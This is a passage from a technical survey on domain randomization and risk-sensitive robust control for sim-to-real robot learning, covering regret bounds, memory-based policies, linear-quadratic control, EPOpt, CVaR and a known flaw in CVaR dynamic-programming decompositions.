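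$$\frac{C}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon.$$

Here $1/\nu_\epsilon$ replaces the number of models $M$, and a similar expression replaces the earlier $C$. The new expression depends on how varied the models' predictions are and is still of order $\sqrt{H}$, up to logarithmic factors.

With several parameters, $\nu_\epsilon$ can be tiny. If a tenth of each parameter's range counts as close to the real value, three parameters give $\nu_\epsilon = 0.001$ and five give 0.00001, so the guarantee multiplies $C$ by 1,000 or 100,000. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that the result depends on drawing models very close to the real one with at least constant probability, a condition that rarely holds in continuous problems.

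The smoothness condition is also too weak as stated, because it restricts only the trained policy. Chen and colleagues use an example with two actions to show what happens without smoothness, and the same example shows this weakness. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives less than 0.25 in every model except one, where it gives 1. With 1,000 steps and 4,005 models, trying the second action even once loses more reward on average than it could gain, so the domain-randomized policy never tries it. If the exceptional model is the real one, the policy gets a total reward of 500 when it could have gotten 1,000. But it gets 500 in *every* model, so it satisfies the smoothness condition even if the designer counts all the models as close to one another.

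The proof fails at the step that compares returns in all the models with the best return in the real environment. It works if we also assume that the real environment's best policy earns similar returns in nearby models, which adds another $L\epsilon$ to the bound. This is reasonable for most physical parameters over short periods, but over long periods a slight change in friction can determine whether a policy succeeds, and $L$ becomes large.

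### Why the policy needs memory

Both constructed strategies depend on remembering what has happened. Suppose a robot must pick up a part 1,000 times, and only one of ten grips works because the part's weight is unevenly distributed inside. A different grip works in each of the ten models. The part returns to its starting position after each attempt, so every attempt begins in the same state. A policy without memory succeeds 100 times on average over the models, whichever grips it chooses. A policy with memory can try the grips in turn and keep the one that works, so it fails at most nine times.

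Domain randomization finds such a strategy without explicit instruction to identify the model, because identifying it raises the average return. The main bound is loose in this example. If each attempt takes two steps, the diameter is 2 and the bound on the gap is about 8,900, roughly a thousand times the actual loss.

Memory can matter even more in control problems, where a wrong response makes things worse. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a system with a single state variable,

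$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t,$$

in which $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, the state grows by 10 percent per step in both cases. A memoryless linear controller $u_t = kx_t$ is stable only if $|a+k| < 1$. For $a = 1.1$ this requires $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1, and for $a = -1.1$ it requires $k$ between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single $k$ works for both.

The controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which responds to the *previous* state, stabilizes both systems. The state tends to keep its sign from one step to the next when $a$ is positive and to alternate when $a$ is negative. The previous state therefore carries information about the sign of $a$, which gives the correction the right direction. In both systems, the state eventually shrinks by about 15 percent per step. The controller never estimates $a$, so a policy can use memory to adapt without a separate step to identify the model.

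Controllers need longer memories for harder problems. Fujinami and colleagues trained linear controllers to balance a simulated pendulum whose mass and length each ranged from 0.5 to 5. They sampled ten pendulums and lengthened the controller's memory whenever training stalled. The cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the current state and the four before it. For three or more systems, no general procedure can determine how much memory a linear controller needs to stabilize them all.

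If the unknown sign is on the control term instead, as in $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$ with $b$ equal to 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller stabilizes both systems, even with memory. A nonlinear policy could push once, observe which way the state moves and then choose its response. Recurrent neural networks, such as those OpenAI used for its robot hand, can in principle represent such policies.

### Results for linear control

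Chen and colleagues assume that training can find the best average policy. Fujinami and colleagues partly justify this assumption for linear quadratic control. They prove that policy-gradient training converges to the linear controller with the lowest average cost over the sampled systems, for a fixed length of memory. The starting controller must stabilize all the systems and have a cost within a factor of eight of the best. To find such a controller, they first give later costs little weight and then gradually increase that weight.

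The systems must also be close to one another, and the permitted distance shrinks as the memory gets longer. The pendulum experiment suggests the opposite, because a longer memory helped the controller cope with very different systems. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it.

Averaging is stricter in this setting than in the polished-floor example. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a single sampled system that the controller fails to stabilize makes the average infinite. Minimizing the average therefore forces the controller to stabilize every system in the sample. A very large penalty for failure can have a similar effect in an ordinary reinforcement learning task, although a finite penalty may barely change the average if failures are rare enough.

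Hu and colleagues study linear systems with hidden states and noisy sensors. They prove that the gap is of order $\sqrt{H}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no policy can improve on this growth rate in general. Their result is for a different training objective, which minimizes the largest loss over all the models:

$$\min_\pi \max_i \big(V_i^* - V_i^\pi\big)$$

Choosing the policy with the smallest worst loss avoids the factor $M$, because that policy can't lose more than $C$ if some other policy achieves $C$. On the ten floors, this method would choose the careful gait. Hu and colleagues, who write the objective in terms of costs, call the method robust adversarial training, but RARL maximizes the worst *return* rather than minimizing the worst loss. If every gait does badly on one very slippery floor, that floor can determine RARL's choice while having little influence on the largest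 loss.

The proof uses a strategy in which the learner estimates the system from a short window of recent observations, whose length grows only logarithmically with $H$. A short window is enough because the influence of old observations fades quickly in the systems considered. The result also requires the real system to be stable without control, which excludes tasks such as balancing a pole.

### How far the explanation reaches on real robots

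Many current policies have no memory. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) defines the goal as a policy that maps the current state to an action and maximizes average return over the randomized simulators, and trains it with PPO. The lemma still applies to such policies, since its proof works for any class of policies that contains $\hat\pi$, but $C$ is now the loss of the best memoryless compromise. That loss is small if one behaviour suits every model, as a cautious gait may suit a range of floors, but can be nearly the whole return if different models require different behaviours. When a memoryless policy transfers well, it is probably because the models were similar enough for one behaviour to work, rather than because the policy inferred the physics.

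A recent hardware experiment illustrates that many factors besides randomization affect transfer. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained one neural network to swing up a pole on a motorized cart and another to balance it, both using only the current state as input. The balancing policy was trained in one accurate simulator without randomized physics, and on the real cart it kept the pole upright after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. The first swing-up policy, also trained without randomization, reversed the motor voltage so abruptly that it broke a wheel within two seconds.

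Xu and Tran then randomized the parameters, gradually widening their ranges, and added a filter that smoothed the voltage. The new swing-up policy worked in all their experiments without any training on the real cart. Because they changed the filter and the training together, comparing this policy with the first doesn't isolate the effect of randomization. The theory is of little use for separating the two. The balancing policy trained on episodes of at most 2,000 steps, for which the main bound with ten models and a diameter of 10 is 22 times the maximum return. Xu and Tran also point out that the known bounds for domain randomization require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas a motor voltage varies continuously.

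Adding memory makes training harder. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) treats vehicle powertrain control as a latent MDP and looks for a history-dependent policy. According to the paper, constantly resampling the physics makes it harder to learn an effective policy from scratch. By the lemma, any resulting shortfall in the average can be up to $M$ times as large in the real environment.

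The hardest assumption to check is that the real environment is among the simulated models. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that simulators commonly omit or simplify, including links that bend under load, contact between deforming surfaces, parts that wear out, and batteries whose voltage drops when the motors work hard. Small errors can accumulate over an episode. If the real dynamics depart from the nearest simulated model with probability 0.001 at each step, up to 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes can include at least one departure.

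Randomizing more parameters can cover some of the effects a simulator leaves out, but not others. A range of motor strengths can imitate a weak battery, but no choice of friction or mass will make a simulated rigid link bend. Another approach is to have the robot stop when it encounters something unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) does this for policies that imitate an expert, with guarantees on how often the robot stops in the training environment and how much it loses before stopping in a new one.

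## How wide to randomize

Domain randomization needs a range for each uncertain parameter. In the method's original form, as Fickinger and colleagues describe it, engineers choose broad uniform ranges that look reasonable and often adjust them by hand. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real robot, while one that is too wide trains the policy for robots that don't exist, which worsens its performance on the real one. The latent MDP bounds assume that the real environment is among the simulated ones and give little help in choosing the range. For linear systems, theory shows how the width should depend on the amount of data.

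### Three ways to use an estimated model

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller with the lowest average cost for a linear system with random noise $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t.$$

If the designer knows $A$ and $B$, a standard equation gives the best controller, which has the form $u_t = Kx_t$. Otherwise the designer can run experiments with random inputs and estimate $A$ and $B$ by least squares. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare three ways to use the estimate:

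- *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as the truth.
- *Robust control* considers every plausible model and minimizes the largest excess cost, meaning the cost above the best achievable for that model. (The usual version minimizes the largest cost itself.)
- *Domain randomization* minimizes the average cost over the plausible models.

They illustrate the danger of the first approach with a one-variable system, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, whose cost per step is $x_t^2 + 1000u_t^2$. The true $a$ is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. The cost penalizes control heavily, so the certainty-equivalent controller acts weakly, with $u_t = -0.042x_t$. The real state then grows by about 0.8 percent per step, and the cost is infinite.

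Suppose the designer considers any $a$ between 0.96 and 1.06 plausible. The table gives the average cost per step of each controller for three possible true values of $a$, calculated from the formulas for this system with a noise variance of 1.

| True $a$ | Best possible | Certainty equivalence | Domain randomization | Robust control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 14 | 20 | 36 | 40 |
| 1.01 (the estimate) | 44 | 44 | 56 | 58 |
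| 1.05 | 112 | Infinite | 123 | 117 |

Randomizing over this range raises the cost by about a quarter if the estimate is right, but it keeps the system stable if $a$ is really 1.05. This is because a controller that left any part of the range unstable would have infinite average cost.

### A range taken from the data

Fujinami and colleagues propose drawing the models uniformly from a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. Let $\theta$ be the list of unknown entries of $A$ and $B$, $d$ their number, $\hat\theta$ the estimate and $N$ the number of experiments. The ellipsoid contains every $\theta$ with

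$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \big(N\hat F\big)(\theta - \hat\theta) \;\le\; 16\Big(d + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

The matrix $\hat F$ is the estimated Fisher information, which measures how much one experiment reveals about each combination of parameters. Given enough experiments, the ellipsoid contains the true system with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For a single unknown at 95 percent confidence, the range extends 8.7 standard errors to each side of the estimate, more than four times as far as an ordinary 95 percent interval. If each experiment contributes a Fisher information of 100, 300 experiments give a range of plus or minus 0.05, as in the table. Halving the range takes four times as many experiments.

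The shape of the ellipsoid also matters. A robot's logs may determine the ratio of motor strength to mass quite precisely but leave both quantities uncertain. Separate ranges for the two would include many combinations that the data rule out, such as a strong motor on a light robot, while the ellipsoid excludes them.

### Excess cost and burn-in

The theory compares the methods by their excess cost on the real system after $N$ experiments. For large $N$, one term of each bound dominates. Let $F$ be the true Fisher information, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives that describes how errors in the estimate raise the cost of the resulting controller. Up to constant factors, the leading terms are

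$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N} \;\text{ for certainty equivalence and domain randomization,} \qquad \frac{d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert}{N} \;\text{ for robust control.}$$

Andrew Wagenmaker and coauthors showed in 2021 that no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor. The trace adds up how much errors in each direction raise the cost. The norm in the robust bound measures only the direction where errors raise the cost most, and the factor $d$ counts that direction once for every unknown. With three states and three inputs there are 18 unknowns. If the data determine all of them equally well, the robust term is 18 times the trace term when only one unknown affects the cost, and the two terms are equal when all the unknowns affect it equally.

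The theorem for domain randomization has a large constant, which multiplies the trace term by about 48 with 18 unknowns at 95 percent confidence. About four fifths of that factor comes from the width of the range and the rest from the error in the estimate. A range of zero width, which is certainty equivalence, would minimize the bound. Fujinami and colleagues instead choose the widest range that leaves the rate unchanged, hoping the extra width helps when data are scarce.

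Each bound holds only after a *burn-in*, a number of experiments large enough for the proof to work. The burn-in depends on $P$, the solution of the equation that gives the optimal controller. In the one-variable example, $P$ is the optimal cost, 112.4. The table lists the factors that differ between the burn-ins.

| Method | Factor in the burn-in | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
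| Robust control | The larger of $\lVert P\rVert^4$ and $1/r^2$ | $2 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Domain randomization | $\lVert P\rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B\rVert,1)^{16}$ | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |

The radius $r$ measures how much uncertainty a single controller can handle. Any set of models closer than $r$ to the true one must include a model whose optimal controller stabilizes all the others. In the example, designing for the largest plausible $a$ works for any set between 0.3 and 1.8, so $r$ is 0.75. A general formula guarantees only an $r$ of $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which would make the robust burn-in longer than the other two, so the advantage of robust control has to be checked for each system.

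These numbers are sufficient conditions, not predictions of how much data a designer needs. Running 200 million experiments on a one-variable system, for example, would be impractical. Comparing the numbers shows where the proofs are stronger, but a method with a longer proven burn-in may still need less data in practice.

### What is proved and what is simulated

The proven burn-in is longer for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence, even though domain randomization is supposed to help when data are scarce. It is longer because the proof requires a range so narrow that the certainty-equivalent controller already stabilizes every model in it. In the one-variable example, the range for $a$ can be at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ wide, which is too narrow to prevent the failure.

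For wider ranges, Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the controller does very badly near the true system but well elsewhere, as the fast gait did in the previous section.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization matches the optimal leading term, up to a constant | Proved |
| The excess cost of robust control falls as $1/N$, not just $1/\sqrt{N}$ as in earlier analyses | Proved |
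| The robust bound can apply with less data than the bound for certainty equivalence | Proved, for systems with a large enough $r$ |
| The larger leading term of robust control is unavoidable | Conjectured, with support from simulation |
| The burn-in of domain randomization lies between those of the other two | Conjectured, with support from simulation |

The main simulation used a slightly unstable system with three states, three inputs and a very small penalty on the state, and was run across 500 random seeds. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, the excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust control, and eventually fell at the same rate as that of certainty equivalence.

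A second simulation compared certainty equivalence with domain randomization on a nonlinear pendulum, over 100 seeds. Domain randomization again did better with little data, and with more data the two improved at the same rate. The test did not include robust control, which requires solving matrix inequalities that are demanding even for linear systems, whereas domain randomization needs only gradients of the cost.

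### Fresh systems at every step

A designer who has chosen a range still has to minimize the average cost over it. The simplest approach is to draw a fixed set of systems and train on those. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) do this in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, evaluating the current controller on every system and then moving it part of the way toward an improved one. They prove that a small enough step keeps all the sampled systems stable, unlike the adversarial training that destabilized a one-variable system. They also prove that the cost converges to its minimum at a steady rate, but this proof assumes *gradient dominance*, meaning that the cost can be far above its minimum only where the gradient is large.

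A controller that stabilizes every sampled system may not stabilize every system in the range. If a designer draws eight pendulum lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, the shortest is on average 0.27 metres and the longest 0.73, so training tends to miss the extremes. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) instead draw new systems at every gradient step, as robotics engineers usually do.

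They prove that with exact gradients, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining excess cost. With sampled gradients, training gets within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum with high probability, if each step averages over enough systems. The required number grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the target error takes about four times as many systems per step. Further steps may not bring any improvement.

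The proof needs a starting controller that stabilizes the whole range and is already fairly good. It also needs the systems to be almost identical, because it derives gradient dominance from their closeness. The diameter of the range must be at most

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000\,\max(\lVert\theta\rVert,1)\,J^6},$$

where $J$ is the optimal cost of the worst system in the range and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the size of the largest. Under the paper's assumptions $J$ is at least 1, so the diameter can never exceed 0.00002. In the one-variable example it must be below $10^{-17}$, which is less than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in standard computer arithmetic. Nguyen-Le and Matni themselves call such conditions very restrictive.

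The experiment went far beyond them. It used a linearized cart and pole whose pole length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, with eight systems per step and 1,000 independent trials. Drawing new systems at each step produced controllers with a lower average cost and less variation between trials than reusing a fixed set of eight, but training took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. The experimenters tuned the step size and batch size by hand rather than taking them from the theorem.

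A much looser limit applies to any memoryless linear controller, which can stabilize the one-variable system over a range of $a$ only if the range is less than 2 wide. For a wider range, the designer has to add memory. Fujinami and colleagues used one step of memory to stabilize the pair 1.1 and −1.1, which is just beyond the limit.

### Fitting the range to logged data

Offline domain randomization learns the range from recordings of the real system. It assumes that the simulator's parameters $\xi$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and chooses the pair that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

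$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma} \; \sum_{i} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\big].$$

The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. DROPO, a method of this kind that Gabriele Tiboni and coauthors published in 2023, transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks, according to Fickinger and colleagues. Their own paper has no experiments but proves that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, with a width of zero, as the data grow. The proof assumes that:

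- the simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with the parameters;
- the parameters lie in a known, bounded region;
- every recorded transition has at least some fixed probability under every candidate distribution;
- only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the real behaviour in the recorded situations.

Under these conditions, the estimate converges in probability, meaning that large errors become ever less likely. If there is also a limit on how quickly the log-likelihood can change with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the estimate converges with probability one. The third condition fails for ordinary Gaussian noise, but a weaker condition on very unlikely transitions is enough for convergence in probability.

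If the data don't satisfy the fourth condition, the fit converges to a set of distributions that fit the data equally well. For instance, recordings of a robot standing still contain little information about the friction under a moving foot. The theorem doesn't give the size of this set.

The previous section's bounds for continuous parameters are weak when few draws land close to the real system, and convergence would strengthen them. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution eventually puts more than half its probability within any chosen distance of the truth, but they don't prove how much data this takes. In the example with three parameters, reaching that point would reduce the factor $1/\nu_\epsilon$ in the bounds from 1,000 to less than 2.

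The fitted width also differs from a confidence range because it measures how much the parameters seem to vary from one transition to the next. The formula averages over the parameters separately for every transition, as if they changed at each step. A fixed parameter can therefore get a width of zero even when the data determine it poorly. Suppose the log of the one-variable system contains ten transitions from the same state, and the simulator has the correct noise level. The fitted width is positive only if the outcomes scatter more than the noise level predicts. About 65 percent of the time they don't, and the fit returns a single value of $a$ that may be wrong. The confidence ellipsoid is widest when data are scarce, so it is safer for small datasets.

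### What robustness costs in linear control

A designer who knows the system perfectly may still want a margin against disturbances. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculate how much this margin reduces ordinary performance. Their controller faces random noise plus an adversary penalized by $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared disturbance, as in $H_\infty$ control. They then measure the controller's performance with the adversary removed.

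For large $\gamma$, the upper and lower bounds on the extra cost both fall as $\gamma^{-4}$, so doubling $\gamma^2$ cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The table shows this for the one-variable system with $a = 1.05$. Its last column gives the largest true $a$ at which the controller keeps the system stable.

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Cost without the adversary | Stable up to $a =$ |
|---|---|---|
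| No adversary | 112.4 | 1.106 |
| 16,000 | 112.8 | 1.113 |
| 8,000 | 114.0 | 1.120 |
| 4,000 | 119.4 | 1.139 |
| 2,000 | 150.0 | 1.204 |

A little extra margin barely reduces performance, but the loss grows quickly as the margin increases. A disturbance proportional to the state has the same effect as a change in $a$, so guarding against disturbances also widens the range of systems that remain stable. This correspondence is less exact in larger systems.

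The performance lost to robustness also depends on how easily the inputs can steer the system. Lee and colleagues varied this in a two-state system where the input acts directly on the second state and affects the first only through a coupling $\rho$. As they lowered $\rho$ from 1.2 to 0.3, the performance gap between the ordinary and the robust controller widened. On a linearized model of a Boeing 747, the ordinary controller did best under purely random noise, and the robust one did nearly as well. The robust controller did best when the average disturbance drifted slowly or when an adversary was present.

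### Robots that make and break contact

Walking and grasping robots violate the assumptions behind these calculations. When a foot lands or a finger slips, the dynamics change abruptly, so no single pair of matrices $A$ and $B$ describes the motion. The formula for the excess cost also holds only if the cost varies smoothly with errors in the estimate, but an error of a millimetre in leg length can make a foot catch on a step instead of clearing it.

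Fickinger and colleagues argue that contact is less of a problem for fitting parameters. The next state may jump as the robot's position changes, but they expect a small change in mass or friction to change the probabilities of the possible next states only slightly. This is plausible for most of a run if the simulator includes some noise. The assumption fails near thresholds like the edge of the step, and a walking robot passes such thresholds with every stride.

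A more basic problem is that the simulator may have no setting that matches the real robot. Fickinger and colleagues bound the extra loss in this case by $4H^2\Delta$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the real and fitted next-state distributions. With 1,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.00025. If the foot holds in the simulator but slips in reality, $\Delta$ can be close to 1. The bound also assumes that the parameters are redrawn at every training step, while engineers normally keep them fixed for an episode.

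Fujinami and colleagues assume that the true system is linear and that the ellipsoid contains it, so the width only has to cover errors from limited data. They suggest that much of domain randomization's success in robotics comes from its tolerance of simulators that are wrong in other ways, but they leave that to future work. More data narrows the ellipsoid even when the simulator can't represent a robot's real contact forces, and the formula can then produce a narrow range around the wrong model.

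## Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

Domain randomization scores a policy by its average return, so good results on most simulators can hide a very bad result on one. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) kept the random simulators but trained only on the episodes with the lowest returns. Their objective lies between the average and the worst case, and equals a worst case over an explicit set of changes. Extending the idea to step-by-step planning proved harder, and a widely used algorithm turned out to be wrong.

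### EPOpt and conditional value at risk

EPOpt repeats three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators at random and run the current policy once in each.
2. Rank the 240 episodes by return and keep the worst share, for example the worst tenth.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary policy-gradient method, using only those 24 episodes.

Training on the worst fraction of episodes from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy had too little chance to discover good behaviour. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 updates and on the worst fraction for the next 100.

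The quantity that EPOpt tries to raise is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, which is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose ten runs give eight returns of 100, one of 40 and one of 20. The mean is 86 and the minimum is 20. The CVaR at level 0.2 is the mean of the worst fifth, $(40+20)/2 = 30$. For a random return $Z$, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_y \Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Z)^+\big] \Big\},$$

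where $(y-Z)^+$ is the shortfall below a target $y$, or zero if the return meets the target. With a target of 40, only the return of 20 falls short, the average shortfall is 2, and the formula gives $40 - 2/0.2 = 30$.

The objective stated in the EPOpt paper ranks simulators by the policy's average return in each, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, so its worst fraction also includes episodes that went badly by chance. Suppose there are two equally likely simulators, one that always gives a return of 50 and another that gives 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average over the worst half, is 50 when ranking simulators and 40 when ranking episodes. The difference was probably small for EPOpt's trained hopping robot, whose 10th-percentile return in each simulator was close to its average there.

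### What EPOpt achieved

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the torso mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia of a simulated one-legged hopper. They then tested each policy on a grid of these parameters:

| Episodes used in training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average physics | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All episodes | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
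| Worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomizing the simulators produced most of the gain in the mean. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5 percent. Training on the worst twentieth, which leaves 12 episodes per update, lowered the mean further and barely changed the 5th percentile.

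In another test, every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, while the other parameters varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when the mass also varied during training.

EPOpt can also update its distribution of simulators using data from the target. When the target's mass and friction were far from the initial guess, it found a good policy with 11 episodes from the target, whereas training from scratch would have taken more than 20,000. However, the target was also a simulator, and the updated distribution could match it.

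### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR has a second, equivalent definition, called its dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 \Big\}.$$

An adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, keeping the total probability at one. In the example with ten returns, if $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise any outcome's probability from 0.1 to as much as 0.5. It puts half the probability on 40 and half on 20, for an expected return of 30.

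If the adversary reweights ten equally likely simulators at a level of 0.1, it can put all the probability on one of them, and the objective becomes the static worst case. In the earlier example of ten floors, this objective selects the careful gait over the fast one if the best achievable return is the same on every floor.

Reweighting cannot add outcomes that the simulators never produce. When every training simulator has a torso mass of 6, no reweighting gives a mass of 9, so the dual form doesn't explain why the hopper is robust to masses it wasn't trained on.

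*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) interprets the same formula as robustness to errors in the dynamics. An adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, and the product of the factors along any run must not exceed a budget $\eta$. The worst expected return under this budget equals the CVaR at level $1/\eta$, provided the adversary can respond to the history. Chow and colleagues let the factors depend only on the current and next states, which is enough if the state records the reward so far.

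Suppose a robot crosses a floor ten times, falls with probability 0.1 each time, and gets up again after a fall. It falls once on average. An adversary that can quadruple the probability of a fall at every crossing raises the average to 4 falls and makes ten falls in a row about a million times as likely. If the adversary can instead multiply the probability of any whole run by at most 4, the worst average is 2.3 falls. Applying CVaR separately at each step, called *nested* or iterated risk, gives the average of 4. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work by Takayuki Osogami showing that nested risk corresponds to a rectangular uncertainty set.

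A small error in the model can exceed the budget if it persists. Suppose the model puts the probability of a fall at 0.10, but the true probability is 0.12. If the robot makes 100 crossings, a run with 18 falls is 4.2 times as likely as the model predicts, so the real floor is outside the set for a budget of 4. EPOpt avoids this problem for the parameters it randomizes, because the simulator draws them once per episode. The adversary's choice of a slippery floor then counts against the budget only once, however many steps the robot takes on it.

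### Exponential risk and a KL penalty

Another way to emphasize bad outcomes is to average an exponential of the return. This objective equals a worst case in which the adversary pays for the KL divergence between its distribution $q$ and the nominal distribution $p$:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big] = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] + \frac{1}{\beta} D(q\,\|\,p) \Big\}.$$

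For the ten returns and $\beta = 0.05$, both sides equal 57.8. The adversary raises the probability of the return of 20 from 0.1 to 0.66, which lowers the expected return to 32.6, and the penalty for this change adds 25.2.

Replacing the penalty on the KL divergence with a hard limit of $\log(1/\alpha)$ gives the *entropic value at risk* (EVaR). At $\alpha = 0.2$, the EVaR of the ten returns is 26.4, lower than their CVaR of 30, because the KL limit allows every reweighting that CVaR allows and some others.

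In linear control, the exponential objective has the same optimal controller as the $H_\infty$ game, a result reviewed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022). Shifting the mean of a standard normal disturbance by $w$ creates a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. If the adversary is penalized $2\gamma^2$ per unit of divergence, the penalty for the shift is $\gamma^2\|w\|^2$, the same as for a disturbance in the game. The shared controller also keeps the system stable under any model error whose $H_\infty$ norm is at most $1/\gamma$.

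Training can still lose this protection. Zhang and colleagues point out that the exponential cost can remain finite as the controller approaches the limit of robust stability. A finite cost doesn't stop a gradient step from crossing that limit.

### A decomposition that overestimates

Planning for the CVaR of a whole episode is difficult because the right amount of caution can depend on what the agent has already earned. Chow and colleagues proposed a Bellman update that stores a risk level alongside the state and adjusts the level after each transition. They built on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that splits the CVaR of a *fixed* policy into CVaRs at the next states. Several later algorithms used the update, including some that plan the motion of automated vehicles.

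*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the update can give the wrong answer however finely the program divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. In the second, its only action gives 10. The objective is the CVaR at level 0.5.

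The adversary chooses how much weight to put on the first state and also reweights the gamble's outcomes within its limits. The table gives the expected reward of each policy:

| Weight on the first state | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all weights | −14 | 0 | 4 |

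A policy must choose an action before the adversary chooses the weight. The gamble therefore has a CVaR of −14 and the safe action has a CVaR of 0, so the best achievable value is 0. The update instead selects the better action for each weight and then takes the minimum, which gives 4. No policy can achieve a value of 4 because the agent never observes the weight. The two actions tie at the weight where the minimum occurs, so the algorithm may choose the gamble.

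Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the error always makes a policy look safer than it is. They also show that a single policy based on the state and the stored risk level can't be optimal for every initial level. In their example with three actions, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a stored level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

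The failure doesn't affect the dual form of CVaR or its interpretation as robustness to model errors. The decomposition remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. For EVaR, Hau and colleagues found that a published decomposition fails even for evaluation. Their corrected version works for evaluation but still fails for choosing a policy.

A similar decomposition does work for *value at risk* (VaR), the threshold that separates the worst fraction of outcomes from the rest. The decomposition takes a maximum over the risk levels at the next states, and swapping the order of this maximum and the maximum over actions doesn't change the result. But VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below the threshold are, so replacing the return of 20 in the earlier example with −1,000 would not change the VaR.

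Methods that store the accumulated reward instead of a risk level also avoid the faulty update. For a fixed target $y$ in the first CVaR formula, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below $y$, and it can do this using just the state and the reward so far. EPOpt avoids the update too because it ranks complete episodes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### The cost of discarding good episodes

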